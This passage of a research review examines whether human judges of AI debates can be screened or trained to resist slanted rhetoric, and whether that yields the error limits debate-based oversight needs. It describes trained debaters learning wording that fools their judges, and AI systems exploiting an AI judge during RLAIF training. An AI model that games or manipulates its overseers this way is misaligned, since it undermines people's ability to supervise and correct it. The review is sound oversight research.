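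The estimate combines all four techniques. Their individual effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, since only about 75 people judged each technique, and there was no evidence that one worked better than another. The first row of the table is puzzling because altering the first speaker's case produced no gain over the original debates, and the whole shift came from altering the second speaker's. This could be partly chance, because only 72 people judged the original debates.

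The effect might be smaller in a real debate, because the opponent in this experiment could not respond to the altered speeches. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other's unchanged, so the opponent's replies still addressed the original version and did not point out any new fallacies. The case for debate depends on such replies, which this experiment did not test.

Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge each altered debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. An ordinary attempt at rhetoric would probably have less effect. But training a debater would also select for effective rhetoric, using far more attempts and the verdicts of the judges the debater has to persuade.

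As in the experiments with courtroom judges, some of the alterations changed more than the wording. For example, the verbose versions added a supporting reason, which a judge might reasonably take into account.

Finally, the judges had little else to guide them. Even in the original debates, only about 51% were right, which is close to chance. When judges are evenly divided, a slight push changes many verdicts. If 90% of judges would otherwise have agreed, a push of the same strength (0.37 on the log-odds scale) would have moved verdicts by only about 3.3 percentage points.

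Speaking order may have mattered as well. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. Accuracy varied between stories, from 29% to 72% among judges who explained their verdicts, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

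### Experience, and recognizing the technique

Participants rated their experience of judging debates and of taking part in them, and their familiarity with detective stories and with the technique used in their debate. None of these ratings was associated with better accuracy or with consistent protection against the alterations. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who didn't (p = 0.048), but with this many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

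The estimated odds of siding with the altered side did not change with familiarity with the technique (odds ratio 1.00 per point on a seven-point scale, interval 0.87 to 1.14). The estimate is imprecise, though, because over the six steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, the interval is consistent with the odds falling by more than half (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43) or more than doubling (1.14⁶ ≈ 2.2).

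The design also made protection hard to detect because each person gave only one verdict, as in Mandel and Kapler's experiments. The altered speaker won over 58.6% of judges, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If experienced judges were half as susceptible as inexperienced ones, and each group made up half of the 297 judges who read altered debates, about 55.7% of the experienced judges and 61.5% of the others would side with the altered speaker. The standard error of that difference is 5.7 points, as large as the difference, so the experiment would usually fail to detect it.

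After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased reasoning. About 55% of those who read an altered debate said they had, but so did 49% of those who read an original. Only 88 of the 297 correctly named the altered side. These 88 sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014).

This could mean that judges who recognize rhetoric resist it. But the question came after the verdict, and people may be inclined to call the losing side biased. Suppose nobody could detect anything, and everyone who named a side chose the one they had ruled against 60% of the time. Of those who happened to name the altered side, the share who had ruled for it would be

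(0.586 × 0.4) / (0.586 × 0.4 + 0.414 × 0.6) ≈ 49%,

which is almost exactly what Liu and colleagues found. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask some judges about bias before the verdict.

The 88 judges also had about the same accuracy as the rest (52% versus 51%). This is unsurprising, because the researchers altered the truthful side as often as the false side, so a judge who marks down every manipulative argument will reject a true conclusion as often as a false one. Recognizing rhetoric would improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters used it more than honest ones, but training gives both an incentive to use it.

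The reasons judges gave also suggest that more accurate judges can still be susceptible to persuasion. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, yet in altered debates they sided with the altered speaker 69% of the time. Their higher accuracy may also depend on the story. In one story, 85% of the judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others, but in another the figures were 63% and 76%. Judges who pointed to inconsistencies seemed more resistant, with two of eight siding with the altered speaker, but eight people are too few to support a conclusion.

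### Prior beliefs

A judge who already holds a relevant belief might ignore whatever contradicts it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they thought a development had happened. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again.

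The experiments produced 507 judgments, but the main result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, in which a single AI system argues for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

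The debate group's accuracy began unusually low, so some improvement might have occurred by chance. Before the debate, 54 of the 92 judges were wrong and 38 were right. Of the 23 who changed their minds, 19 moved to the right answer, compared with about 13 or 14 if the changes had been random. Chance doesn't seem to explain most of the gain, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above guessing.

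The next table divides the judges by their general belief about the development. The counts follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report.

| General belief | Right before | Right after | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (47 judges) | 62% | 70% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| False (45 judges) | 20% | 44% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |

Judges with false beliefs gained 24 points and the others gained 9, though neither gain was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. Debate corrected about a third of the errors in both groups, but judges with false beliefs had made twice as many to begin with, so their larger gain does not mean they were easier to correct. A judge's prior belief predicted their accuracy before the debate much better than it predicted whether the debate would change their mind.

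Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on it and 34 with skeptical views, and asked them to judge factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The judges could question the two AI debaters between rounds. Over 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among skeptical ones.

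Debate therefore helped both groups by about 7 points. The paper's summary instead reports gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, because it compares debate with consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from about 63% to 56% and raised that of skeptical judges from 59% to 64%. These opposite effects explain most of the gap between 15.2 and 4.7. The gap is also uncertain, because the interaction between judges' beliefs and the method was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

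In both experiments, people on either side of a question were about equally open to correction, which shows that a judge's beliefs need not prevent good arguments from working. But neither experiment varied the rhetoric while keeping the evidence fixed, so they don't show whether those beliefs make the judge more susceptible to bad arguments.

### Confidence

Judges who are more confident before a debate may be harder to correct. Among Rahman and colleagues' judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. Among those who started with the right answer, debate led 12% of low-confidence judges, 20% of moderate-confidence judges and 13% of high-confidence judges to abandon it, so confident judges were not clearly better at keeping right answers.

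The evidence for this is still weak. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy at each level of confidence but did not test whether the results differed between levels. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more than confident ones, but the difference was not significant.

A judge's confidence after a debate might help an organization decide which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those where the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75%, and just 28% of the verdicts met it.

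In the detective experiment, by contrast, accuracy had no clear relationship with confidence, and judges who gave either of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of siding with the altered speaker, although the interval (0% to 42%) only just excluded a decrease.

One possible reason for the conflict is that Carro and colleagues did not tell their debaters to exploit biases. Judges' confidence may be justified when the arguments are straightforward, but not when a debater has chosen rhetoric for its effect. The detective stories may also have been too difficult for confidence to be informative. Researchers could test whether confidence follows rhetoric by altering debates on questions that judges usually answer correctly. If it does, keeping only the most confident verdicts would make a trained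 debater's tricks more effective.

Judges can also become more confident while checking a claim. In an experiment without debate, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelance workers 48 difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Participants saw an AI system's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the system's answers were usually but not always right. For half of the participants, the system also suggested what to look up.

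Researching the AI system's answer increased participants' confidence in it even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many participants treated finding no contradicting information as support for the answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that fits existing beliefs. Participants were right in the end 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer the system gave.

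A debate at least gives judges the opposing case, which these participants failed to find. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants one short AI-written argument for each answer. People who only chatted with an AI system were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw the two arguments. The system alone scored 75%. Two short arguments are a very limited form of debate, so this is little evidence about longer debates in which the debaters can reply to each other.

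### Panels of judges

A panel of judges might do better than any single judge, provided its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 panels of three from people who had already judged the same debate. The panels' majority vote was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. They also tried weighting each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 would outvote two with confidences of 30 and 40. With weighting, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%, the highest in any of their experiments with people.

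Most of these gains came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual judges were right after reading the debate. If *p* is the chance that each judge is right and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*² × (3 − 2*p*) = 0.586² × (3 − 1.172) ≈ 63%.

Voting therefore added roughly 4 points, about what the formula predicts. Weighted voting had an even smaller advantage over a simple majority, with 47 of the 72 groups (65.3%) compared with 45 (62.5%). A difference of two groups is not good evidence that weighting works, especially if rhetoric sometimes affects judges' confidence.

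The members' beliefs made a much larger difference. After the debate, majority votes were right in 83% of groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but in only 42% of groups where most had started with a false one. An organization that selected judges with similar backgrounds could unknowingly create a panel where most members share a false belief.

Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy either. In one experiment, two to four people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, one person discussed the question with two AI systems, and accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a change that was not statistically significant.

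Carro and colleagues ran similar panels with only AI judges, which matter because models would judge most debates during training. Each panel had seven judges. Discussion lowered accuracy from 51% to 48% in panels based on a single model, a change that was not significant, and raised it from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models and invented backgrounds. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. These judges had been told what to believe at the start, so they may not behave like people, but the result is another reason to value variety on a panel.

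### How much judges differ from one another

The scores of Recchia and colleagues' participants give little sign that anyone was consistently more accurate than the others. Each participant answered 48 questions. If everyone had had the same 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 48), or about 6 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 6 points in one group and 4 in the other.

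The probabilities that participants assigned to the right answers are more informative, and they varied much more between questions than between participants. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.29 across participants and 0.85 across questions. If an average participant gives the right answer to an average question a probability of 77%, a participant one standard deviation above average would give it 82%. An average participant would give 89% to the right answer to a question one standard deviation easier.

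Experience in medicine, law or artificial languages did not significantly predict performance. However, all the participants had already completed a shorter version of the task, which may have made them more alike. The experiment also measured how well people checked a single AI answer, and they might differ more in how they respond to two opposing debaters.

An older experiment suggests how accurate judges can be under better conditions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people at New York University take turns as debaters and judges. Debaters argued over questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read, but they could reveal short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% of the time in consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, accuracy did not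 differ between the two methods.

At least 15 of the 19 judges had a year or more of experience in competitive debate, and everyone learned the correct answer after each debate. The experience, the feedback and the genuine quotations might each help to explain why these judges did so well. The group was too small and too similar to show which characteristics make a good judge, but the mistakes do show one bad habit, which is ending the debate too soon. In a third of them, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before the debaters could answer the judge's final reasoning. Another round would have lowered the judge's score only slightly, by about as much as giving the right answer a probability of 80% instead of 83%.

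### Predictors tested on debate judges

The table lists what these experiments reveal about each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Evidence from debate judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | None in these experiments | Unknown |
| Cognitive reflection | None in these experiments | Unknown |
| Numeracy | None in these experiments | Unknown |
| Domain expertise | Familiarity with detective stories, self-reported (Liu and colleagues) | No protection found |
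| Experience of debating or judging | Self-reported (Liu and colleagues) | No consistent protection found |
| Knowledge of the technique | Self-reported (Liu and colleagues) | No protection found, but a wide margin of error |
| Prior belief | Two experiments (Carro and colleagues, Rahman and colleagues) | Both sides open to correction |
| Confidence before the debate | The same two experiments | Confident judges may be harder to correct |
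| Confidence after the debate | Two experiments (Liu and colleagues, Carro and colleagues) | Conflicting |

These experiments therefore don't test three of the four most studied characteristics, and they test the fourth only weakly. Familiarity with detective fiction comes from a hobby, not from training in a disputed subject, and Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited non-experts. Only the detective experiment measured susceptibility in the strict sense.

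It would be easy to add a short numeracy or reflection test to a similar experiment, but the experiment would need many more verdicts. Suppose judges who scored in the top half on one of these tests were half as susceptible as the rest. With one altered debate per person and effects like those in the detective experiment, researchers would need about 2,300 judges for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person judged 20 debates instead, about 115 people could provide the same number of verdicts, though somewhat more would be needed because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. Repeated verdicts would also help show whether susceptibility to rhetoric is a lasting trait.

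## The case for screening judges, premise by premise

No experiment has yet shown how to recognize, in advance, a debate judge who is hard to sway. An organization that screened its judges, choosing them by a test score taken before they judge, would therefore be relying partly on argument. The argument has five premises:

1. A test score predicts how susceptible a judge will be.
2. Choosing judges by that score reduces the shifts in their verdicts enough to matter.
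3. The reduction lasts when debaters train against the chosen judges.
4. A lower average shift provides the limit on error that the theorems need.
5. The chosen judges don't all make the same mistakes.

Screening could be useful even if some of these premises are false. For example, a test that predicts susceptibility might improve verdicts on debates between systems not trained to persuade. But an organization that wants the theorems' protection needs all five premises to be true.

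### Whether a test score predicts susceptibility

None of the four traits is a strong and consistent predictor. The evidence on need for cognition and cognitive reflection mostly suggests correlations below 0.2 with resistance to framing. Numeracy has better support, but mainly for attribute framing. Domain expertise seems to help mainly with factual questions in the expert's own field.

Because framing tests are unreliable, the true relationships are probably somewhat stronger than the measured ones. A correlation of 0.3 between a test score and a judge's true susceptibility is possible, though optimistic.

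The correlation would also be lower among applicants than among the general public if applicants have more similar scores. Let *r* be the correlation in the public, and let *u* be the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread in the public. If people's scores are all that determines who applies, the correlation among applicants is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.6, this gives about 0.19. Applicants for a job reading long arguments may already be less susceptible than other people, in which case a test would do less to tell them apart. Some would also have seen the better-known test questions before.

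### How much selection reduces the shift

Let a judge's shift be the number of percentage points by which slanted wording raises the chance that the judge rules for the slanted side. Let σ be the standard deviation of shifts across judges, and *r* the correlation between test scores and resistance. A candidate who scores *z* standard deviations above the average should have a shift *r* × *z* × σ points below the average. Averaging over everyone the organization chooses gives

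reduction in average shift = *r* × *i* × σ,

where *i*, the selection intensity, is the average *z* of the people chosen. If scores follow a normal distribution and the organization takes the top tenth, the cutoff is 1.282 standard deviations above the average and *i* is 1.755.

Liu and colleagues found an average shift of 8.6 points. Each of their participants judged only one debate, so the experiment doesn't show how much judges differ. The rest of this example therefore assumes a spread of 10 points, a correlation of 0.3 and a normal distribution of shifts. Choosing the top tenth then lowers the average shift by 0.3 × 1.755 × 10 ≈ 5.3 points, from 8.6 to about 3.3.

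The chosen judges still differ from one another almost as much as the candidates did. If *c* is the cutoff, the standard deviation of their shifts is

σ × √(1 − *r*² × *i* × (*i* − *c*)) = 10 × √(1 − 0.09 × 1.755 × 0.473) ≈ 9.6.

The spread falls so little because a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in shifts. Even when the organization rejects nine candidates out of ten, the share of judges who shift by more than 10 points towards the slanted side falls only from 44% to about 24%. The table shows how the results depend on the correlation.

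| Correlation between test and resistance | Average shift | More than 10 points towards the slanted side | More than 10 points away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 8.6 | 44% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 38% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 5.1 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 24% | 8% |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 13% | 13% |

The last column counts judges who overreact, ruling against a speaker because of the slant. Screening makes them more common because it selects judges with the lowest shifts, including negative ones. These judges are no more stable than gullible ones. For instance, a judge who distrusts all technical language will rule against an honest debater who needs it.

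A spread of 10 points may also be too high. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, a participant one standard deviation above the average gave the right answer a probability only about 5 points higher than an average participant did. This measures accuracy rather than susceptibility, but if shifts also had a spread of 5 points, screening would lower the average shift only from 8.6 to 6.0.

Choosing one candidate in ten also leaves fewer people to judge debates. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists both biased judgment and limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Screening reduces bias but also lowers throughput. The lower throughput may be tolerable, since a model that has learned from a small group's verdicts could judge most of the debates.

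### Testing candidates on debates

An organization could measure the shift directly instead of testing for a trait. Each candidate would read pairs of transcripts with the same evidence and reasoning, but with the wording slanted towards the first speaker in one version and the second speaker in the other. The score would be the difference in how often the candidate ruled for the first speaker between the two versions.

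The reliability of this score depends on the number of pairs, *n*:

reliability = *s*² / (*s*² + *v*/*n*).

Here *s* is the true spread across judges in the difference, and *v* is the chance variance in a single pair. Slanting each version towards a different speaker doubles the effect, so a 10-point spread in shifts becomes a 20-point spread in differences, and *s*² is 0.2² = 0.04. If each verdict is close to a coin toss, its variance is 0.25, so *v* for the two verdicts in a pair is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With 50 pairs, the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.5/50) = 0.8.

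| Pairs of transcripts | Reliability | Correlation with true shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On these assumptions, two pairs of debates would predict a judge's shift better than a trait that correlates with it at 0.3. If the spread of shifts were only 5 points, matching the trait would take five pairs, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 200. A few sample debates would probably still be a better test than a questionnaire about how much the judge enjoys hard thinking.

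A direct trial can also distinguish stable judges from those who overreact. After a trial of 50 pairs, an organization could choose the 10% of candidates whose estimated shift was closest to zero. About 3% of these judges would truly shift by more than 10 points in either direction, compared with about 33% of judges chosen by a trait with a correlation of 0.3.

The main drawback is cost. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session that they expected to take 15 minutes and that included one main debate. At that rate, 50 pairs would take 25 hours and cost $450 per candidate, or $4,500 for each judge hired if one in ten succeeded. The organization could save money by giving everyone 10 pairs and continuing only with the most promising.

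Candidates might also recognize the second version of a debate and repeat their first verdict. To avoid this, the organization could give each person 100 different debates, each slanted towards a randomly chosen side. If verdicts are close to coin tosses, this is as reliable as 50 pairs. If verdicts depend heavily on the evidence, pairs are more efficient because both versions contain the same evidence.

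A trial that varied only the wording would favor candidates who never change their answers, so it should also include pairs in which the evidence changes. Another check would be to repeat the comparison in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, in which AI judges evaluated the same tasks alone, with a single adviser and with a debate. This would show whether a human candidate learns anything from the debate.

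Checking judges' accuracy requires questions with known answers. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues suggest two sources of difficult test problems for oversight research. One is tasks that experts can check easily but other people can't. The other is finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in an AI system's training data. Both would also suit a trial for judges.

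Forecasting offers the best precedent for choosing people by their performance on the task itself. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Good Judgment Project did this. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, and the project scored their forecasts once the outcomes were known. After each year, it put roughly the top 2% in elite teams.

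The chosen forecasters stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions on many topics, even though part of any first-year success is luck and they should have fallen back towards the average. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to ability, skill at the task, motivation and the stimulating environment of the teams, and conclude that superforecasters are partly found and partly made.

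Debate verdicts, unlike forecasts, often can't be scored against the truth. With paired transcripts, an organization can still see whether a verdict changed with the wording, so it could identify stable judges, though not accurate ones, even on questions nobody can check. Forecasters also have the advantage that world events don't adapt to them, whereas debaters can adapt to their judges.

### Debaters who adapt to the chosen judges

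Bowkis and colleagues predict that the remaining mistakes in AI research will be the ones reviewers miss. The same reasoning applies to screened judges, because training rewards a debater for arguments that succeed with them. Training would remove the arguments these judges see through and leave the ones that fool them.

Bowkis and colleagues mention careful selection and training of judges as ways to improve human judgment, but they expect these to be insufficient because even better judges would have human limits. They also warn that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those people make. For example, an AI doing research might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. A screening test built from familiar human rhetoric would not measure whether judges notice such mistakes.

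A rough calculation shows how quickly adaptation could cancel the benefit of screening. Suppose the effects of different slanted wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points around the average shift, for both screened and unscreened judges. A debater who tries several wordings and keeps the most effective one can expect these shifts:

| Wordings tried | Unscreened judges | Screened judges |
|---|---|---|
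| 1 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 21.1 | 15.9 |

The screened judges keep their advantage of about 5 points throughout. But a debater who tries four wordings can sway them about as much as a single wording sways unscreened judges, and debaters try far more than four during training.

Even the 5-point advantage may not last. The calculation assumes that screening protects equally well against every technique, but Berthet found almost no relationship between resistance to framing and resistance to two other biases. If the test covered jargon and long answers, debaters would learn to use other techniques.

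Experiments with AI judges provide some evidence about adaptation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems trained with and without an opponent. Both were trained by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The experiments used mathematics problems with known answers so that the judge could be checked. When a single system was trained without an opponent, its rewards kept rising because it learned to exploit the judge. Debate reduced this exploitation.

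Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training with a weaker judge. When one debater answered and the other criticized the answer, the weaker judge became much less reliable than the standard one. When the first debater could reply to the criticism, the weaker judge was almost as accurate as the standard judge was without a reply. In this comparison, both judges became less reliable at a similar rate during training, but the weaker judge started out less reliable.

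The comparison changes both the judge and the number of turns, so it can't isolate the effect of a better judge. It does suggest that adding a turn to the debate can make up for some weakness in the judge, which might be cheaper than hiring only one candidate in ten. It provides no evidence that starting with a better judge slows the decline.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* gives a more hopeful result, from an image task in which the judge stayed the same. As the AI systems became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell when a single system advised it but stayed level when two systems debated. However, debate barely did better than combining the judge's own verdicts on random parts of the image. An opposing system may help preserve the benefit of a good judge, but the study didn't test whether a benefit from selecting human judges would last.

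Organizations could look for this problem before hiring anyone. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a system produces several arguments and submits the most promising one. In some cases, choosing the best of 10 was enough to expose weaknesses in AI judges. A trial for human judges could include arguments selected this way. Organizations could also leave one technique out of the screening test, then use the trial to check whether the chosen judges resist it. Since debaters would keep improving, organizations would have to repeat the trial with new arguments.

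### From a lower average to a limit on error

Screening lowers the average shift, but the theorems require a limit on errors for the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. An average shift of 3.3 points could mean 3.3 points on every question, or 33 points on a tenth of the questions and none on the rest. In the second case, debaters who learned to steer towards that tenth would face a judge who shifts by 33 points.

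Differences between questions matter more here than differences between judges. If an organization assigns judges at random and debaters can't tell who is judging, the human oracle is effectively a random draw from the whole group, so one judge's overreaction can offset another's gullibility. But these errors offset each other only when both judges react to the same question, and a group whose average shift is zero across all questions may still shift strongly in one direction on some of them.

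The average would be too high for most purposes even if it were the same on every question. Slanting the wording first one way and then the other doubles a shift of 3.3 points to a gap of about 6.7 points, compared with 17.2 before screening. The judges must therefore be wrong at least 6.7% of the time under one of the wordings. In a stable decomposition with ρ = 4, the worst-case error rate grows fourfold at each level. Using the gap as the error rate, which is the most favorable assumption, gives these limits:

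| Levels in the breakdown | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge answers the main question) | 17% | 7% |
| One | 69% | 27% |
| Two | No limit | No limit |

Screening would make a noticeable difference to a shallow debate. But with two levels, the calculated limit on errors exceeds 100% for both groups, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Keeping errors below 10% over three levels would require a gap of less than 0.2 points, and the screened judges' gap is more than 30 times that.

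Stricter selection would not solve the problem. Under the worked example's assumptions, choosing only about the top 1 in 200 candidates would bring the average shift close to zero. But the spread between judges would still be about 9.6 points, and debaters could still look for questions on which the judges leaned one way as a group.

Buhl and colleagues describe a setting in which a low average error rate might be enough. In low-stakes work, no single mistake does serious harm, and developers can keep training the system while it is in use. A few mistakes may then be acceptable, especially if their number is tightly limited. Buhl and colleagues think an AI system that does safety research inside a company could fit this description if its environment is secure and its abilities are not far beyond human ones.

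If every mistake does about the same harm, the total harm is proportional to the average error rate, so lowering the rate is useful even without a guarantee. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the safety case, point out that this reasoning fails when the system helps to assess whether its successor is safe, because one overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error. Screened judges might make that mistake less likely, but an average error rate over thousands of routine questions gives little information about how much less likely.

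### Whether the chosen judges make the same mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic result on panels. *Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* explains that larger juries do better only if each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors' errors are independent. Slanted wording can break both conditions by pushing all the jurors towards the same wrong answer.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) applies this concern to AI debate. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. It also predicts that larger juries won't help when the members share a bias.

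Suppose two panels of nine judges decide by majority vote. The judges on the first panel are screened and are each wrong 10% of the time, but they are all wrong on the same questions. The judges on the second are unscreened and are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another. The screened panel is wrong 10% of the time, the same as each of its members. The unscreened panel is wrong only about 2% of the time, because at least five members have to be wrong on the same question.

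Real judges fall between these extremes. Suppose all the unscreened judges are wrong together on 5% of questions and make their other mistakes independently. Their panel is then wrong about 5.7% of the time, still less often than the screened panel. The unscreened panel loses this advantage once the shared errors reach about 10% of questions. A panel's accuracy therefore depends more on the errors its members share than on how accurate each member is.

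Screening could increase the errors that judges share. Fitz and colleagues found that framing had a stronger effect on numerate people's choices between risks. If that result holds, a panel of highly numerate judges would share a weakness that debaters could exploit when arguing about two risky plans. Screening for a credential could do similar harm, since people with the same training may have learned the same false belief.

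The panel experiments by Carro and colleagues modestly support diverse panels, since discussion helped mixed panels of seven AI judges but not uniform ones. Enlarging a panel from three to seven judges brought no reliable gain.

Requiring AI judges to agree worked less well than letting them vote independently, which at least preserves whatever differences they have. In uniform panels of three that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority.

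These experiments leave the effect of diversity uncertain. The mixed panels varied both the AI models and the invented backgrounds, so either could have caused the improvement, and Carro and colleagues did not test voting with mixed panels. Their debaters also argued for fixed answers instead of searching for claims that would fool the panel. Voudouris and colleagues consider that kind of search the crucial test.

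A better method of combining verdicts may help when only some judges are vulnerable. *RoPoLL*, a study of panels of AI judges, shows that one corrupted judge can distort an ordinary average without limit. If four judges give an argument a score of 7 and a fifth gives it 1,000, the average is about 206 but the median is still 7. The study's method can tolerate corruption in up to half of the panel. However, yes-or-no votes already limit each judge's influence. No such method can help if the same argument fools most of the panel.

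An organization could keep some of the benefits of both screening and diversity by choosing the best candidates within each of several professions or backgrounds. This gives up little of the benefit of screening if the groups have similar scores. A direct trial allows a more precise selection, because having candidates judge the same debates shows which of them make the same mistakes.

Suppose a trial contains 50 debates, and slanted wording sways two candidates on the same six. If both join a panel of three, they will outvote the third member on all six. Now suppose it sways three other candidates on nine debates each, with no overlap. They are worse judges individually, but a panel of the three would never have a swayed majority. The organization would do better to choose the second panel, although trained debaters would then have a reason to look for arguments that sway two of its members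 at once.

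## The case for training judges, premise by premise

Screening can only choose among the people who apply, and strict screening rejects most of them. An organization could instead train everyone it hires. The case for training requires four things to be true: training makes judges less susceptible to slanted wording, the improvement lasts until they judge real debates, it carries over to subjects and techniques the course didn't cover, and the training doesn't simply make judges distrust everything. If the effect wore off in a month, for instance, the organization would have to repeat the course every month.

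### Whether training reduces bias

Some of the most encouraging results come from *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), which reports two experiments run for an American intelligence research agency. In each, about 240 people either watched an instructional video or played a detective game for about an hour. One experiment covered confirmation bias and two errors in how people see themselves and others. The other covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. The game showed players how biased their decisions had been, then gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

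The table shows how much scores on bias tests fell. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, which are the changes measured in standard deviations.

| Training | Right after training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% (1.68) | 35% after 8 weeks (1.11) |
| Video, first experiment | 19% (0.69) | 20% after 8 weeks (0.66) |
| Game, second experiment | 32% (1.74) | 24% after 12 weeks (1.16) |
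| Video, second experiment | 26% (1.75) | 19% after 12 weeks (1.07) |

These are large effects for an hour of training, but the experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. A review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describes another experiment that checked for this. People who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though not by as much as people who played the games.

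Knowing about a bias was not enough to prevent it. In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored higher than players on a test of recognizing biases (69 against 59 out of 100), but their own bias fell less than half as much. Similarly, in the detective debates, being familiar with a rhetorical technique did not detectably protect judges from it. A course for judges should therefore have them decide cases and show them their mistakes, not just describe the techniques.

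If training reduced judges' shifts by as much as the game reduced other biases after two or three months, the average shift in the detective debates would fall from 8.6 points to between 5.6 and 6.6. In the screening example, the shift fell to 3.3 points, but that required turning away nine candidates in ten. An organization could combine the two methods, though neither would come close to the strictest limits in debate theory.

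### Training against framing itself

The six biases in those experiments did not include framing. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) included it in a randomized trial with 154 Hungarian students. Two groups attended a three-hour session on ten biases, and a third had no training. For framing, one trained group heard a presentation with examples and advice. The other had to work out what several different-looking stories had in common, remember or imagine falling for the bias themselves, and plan how to avoid it.

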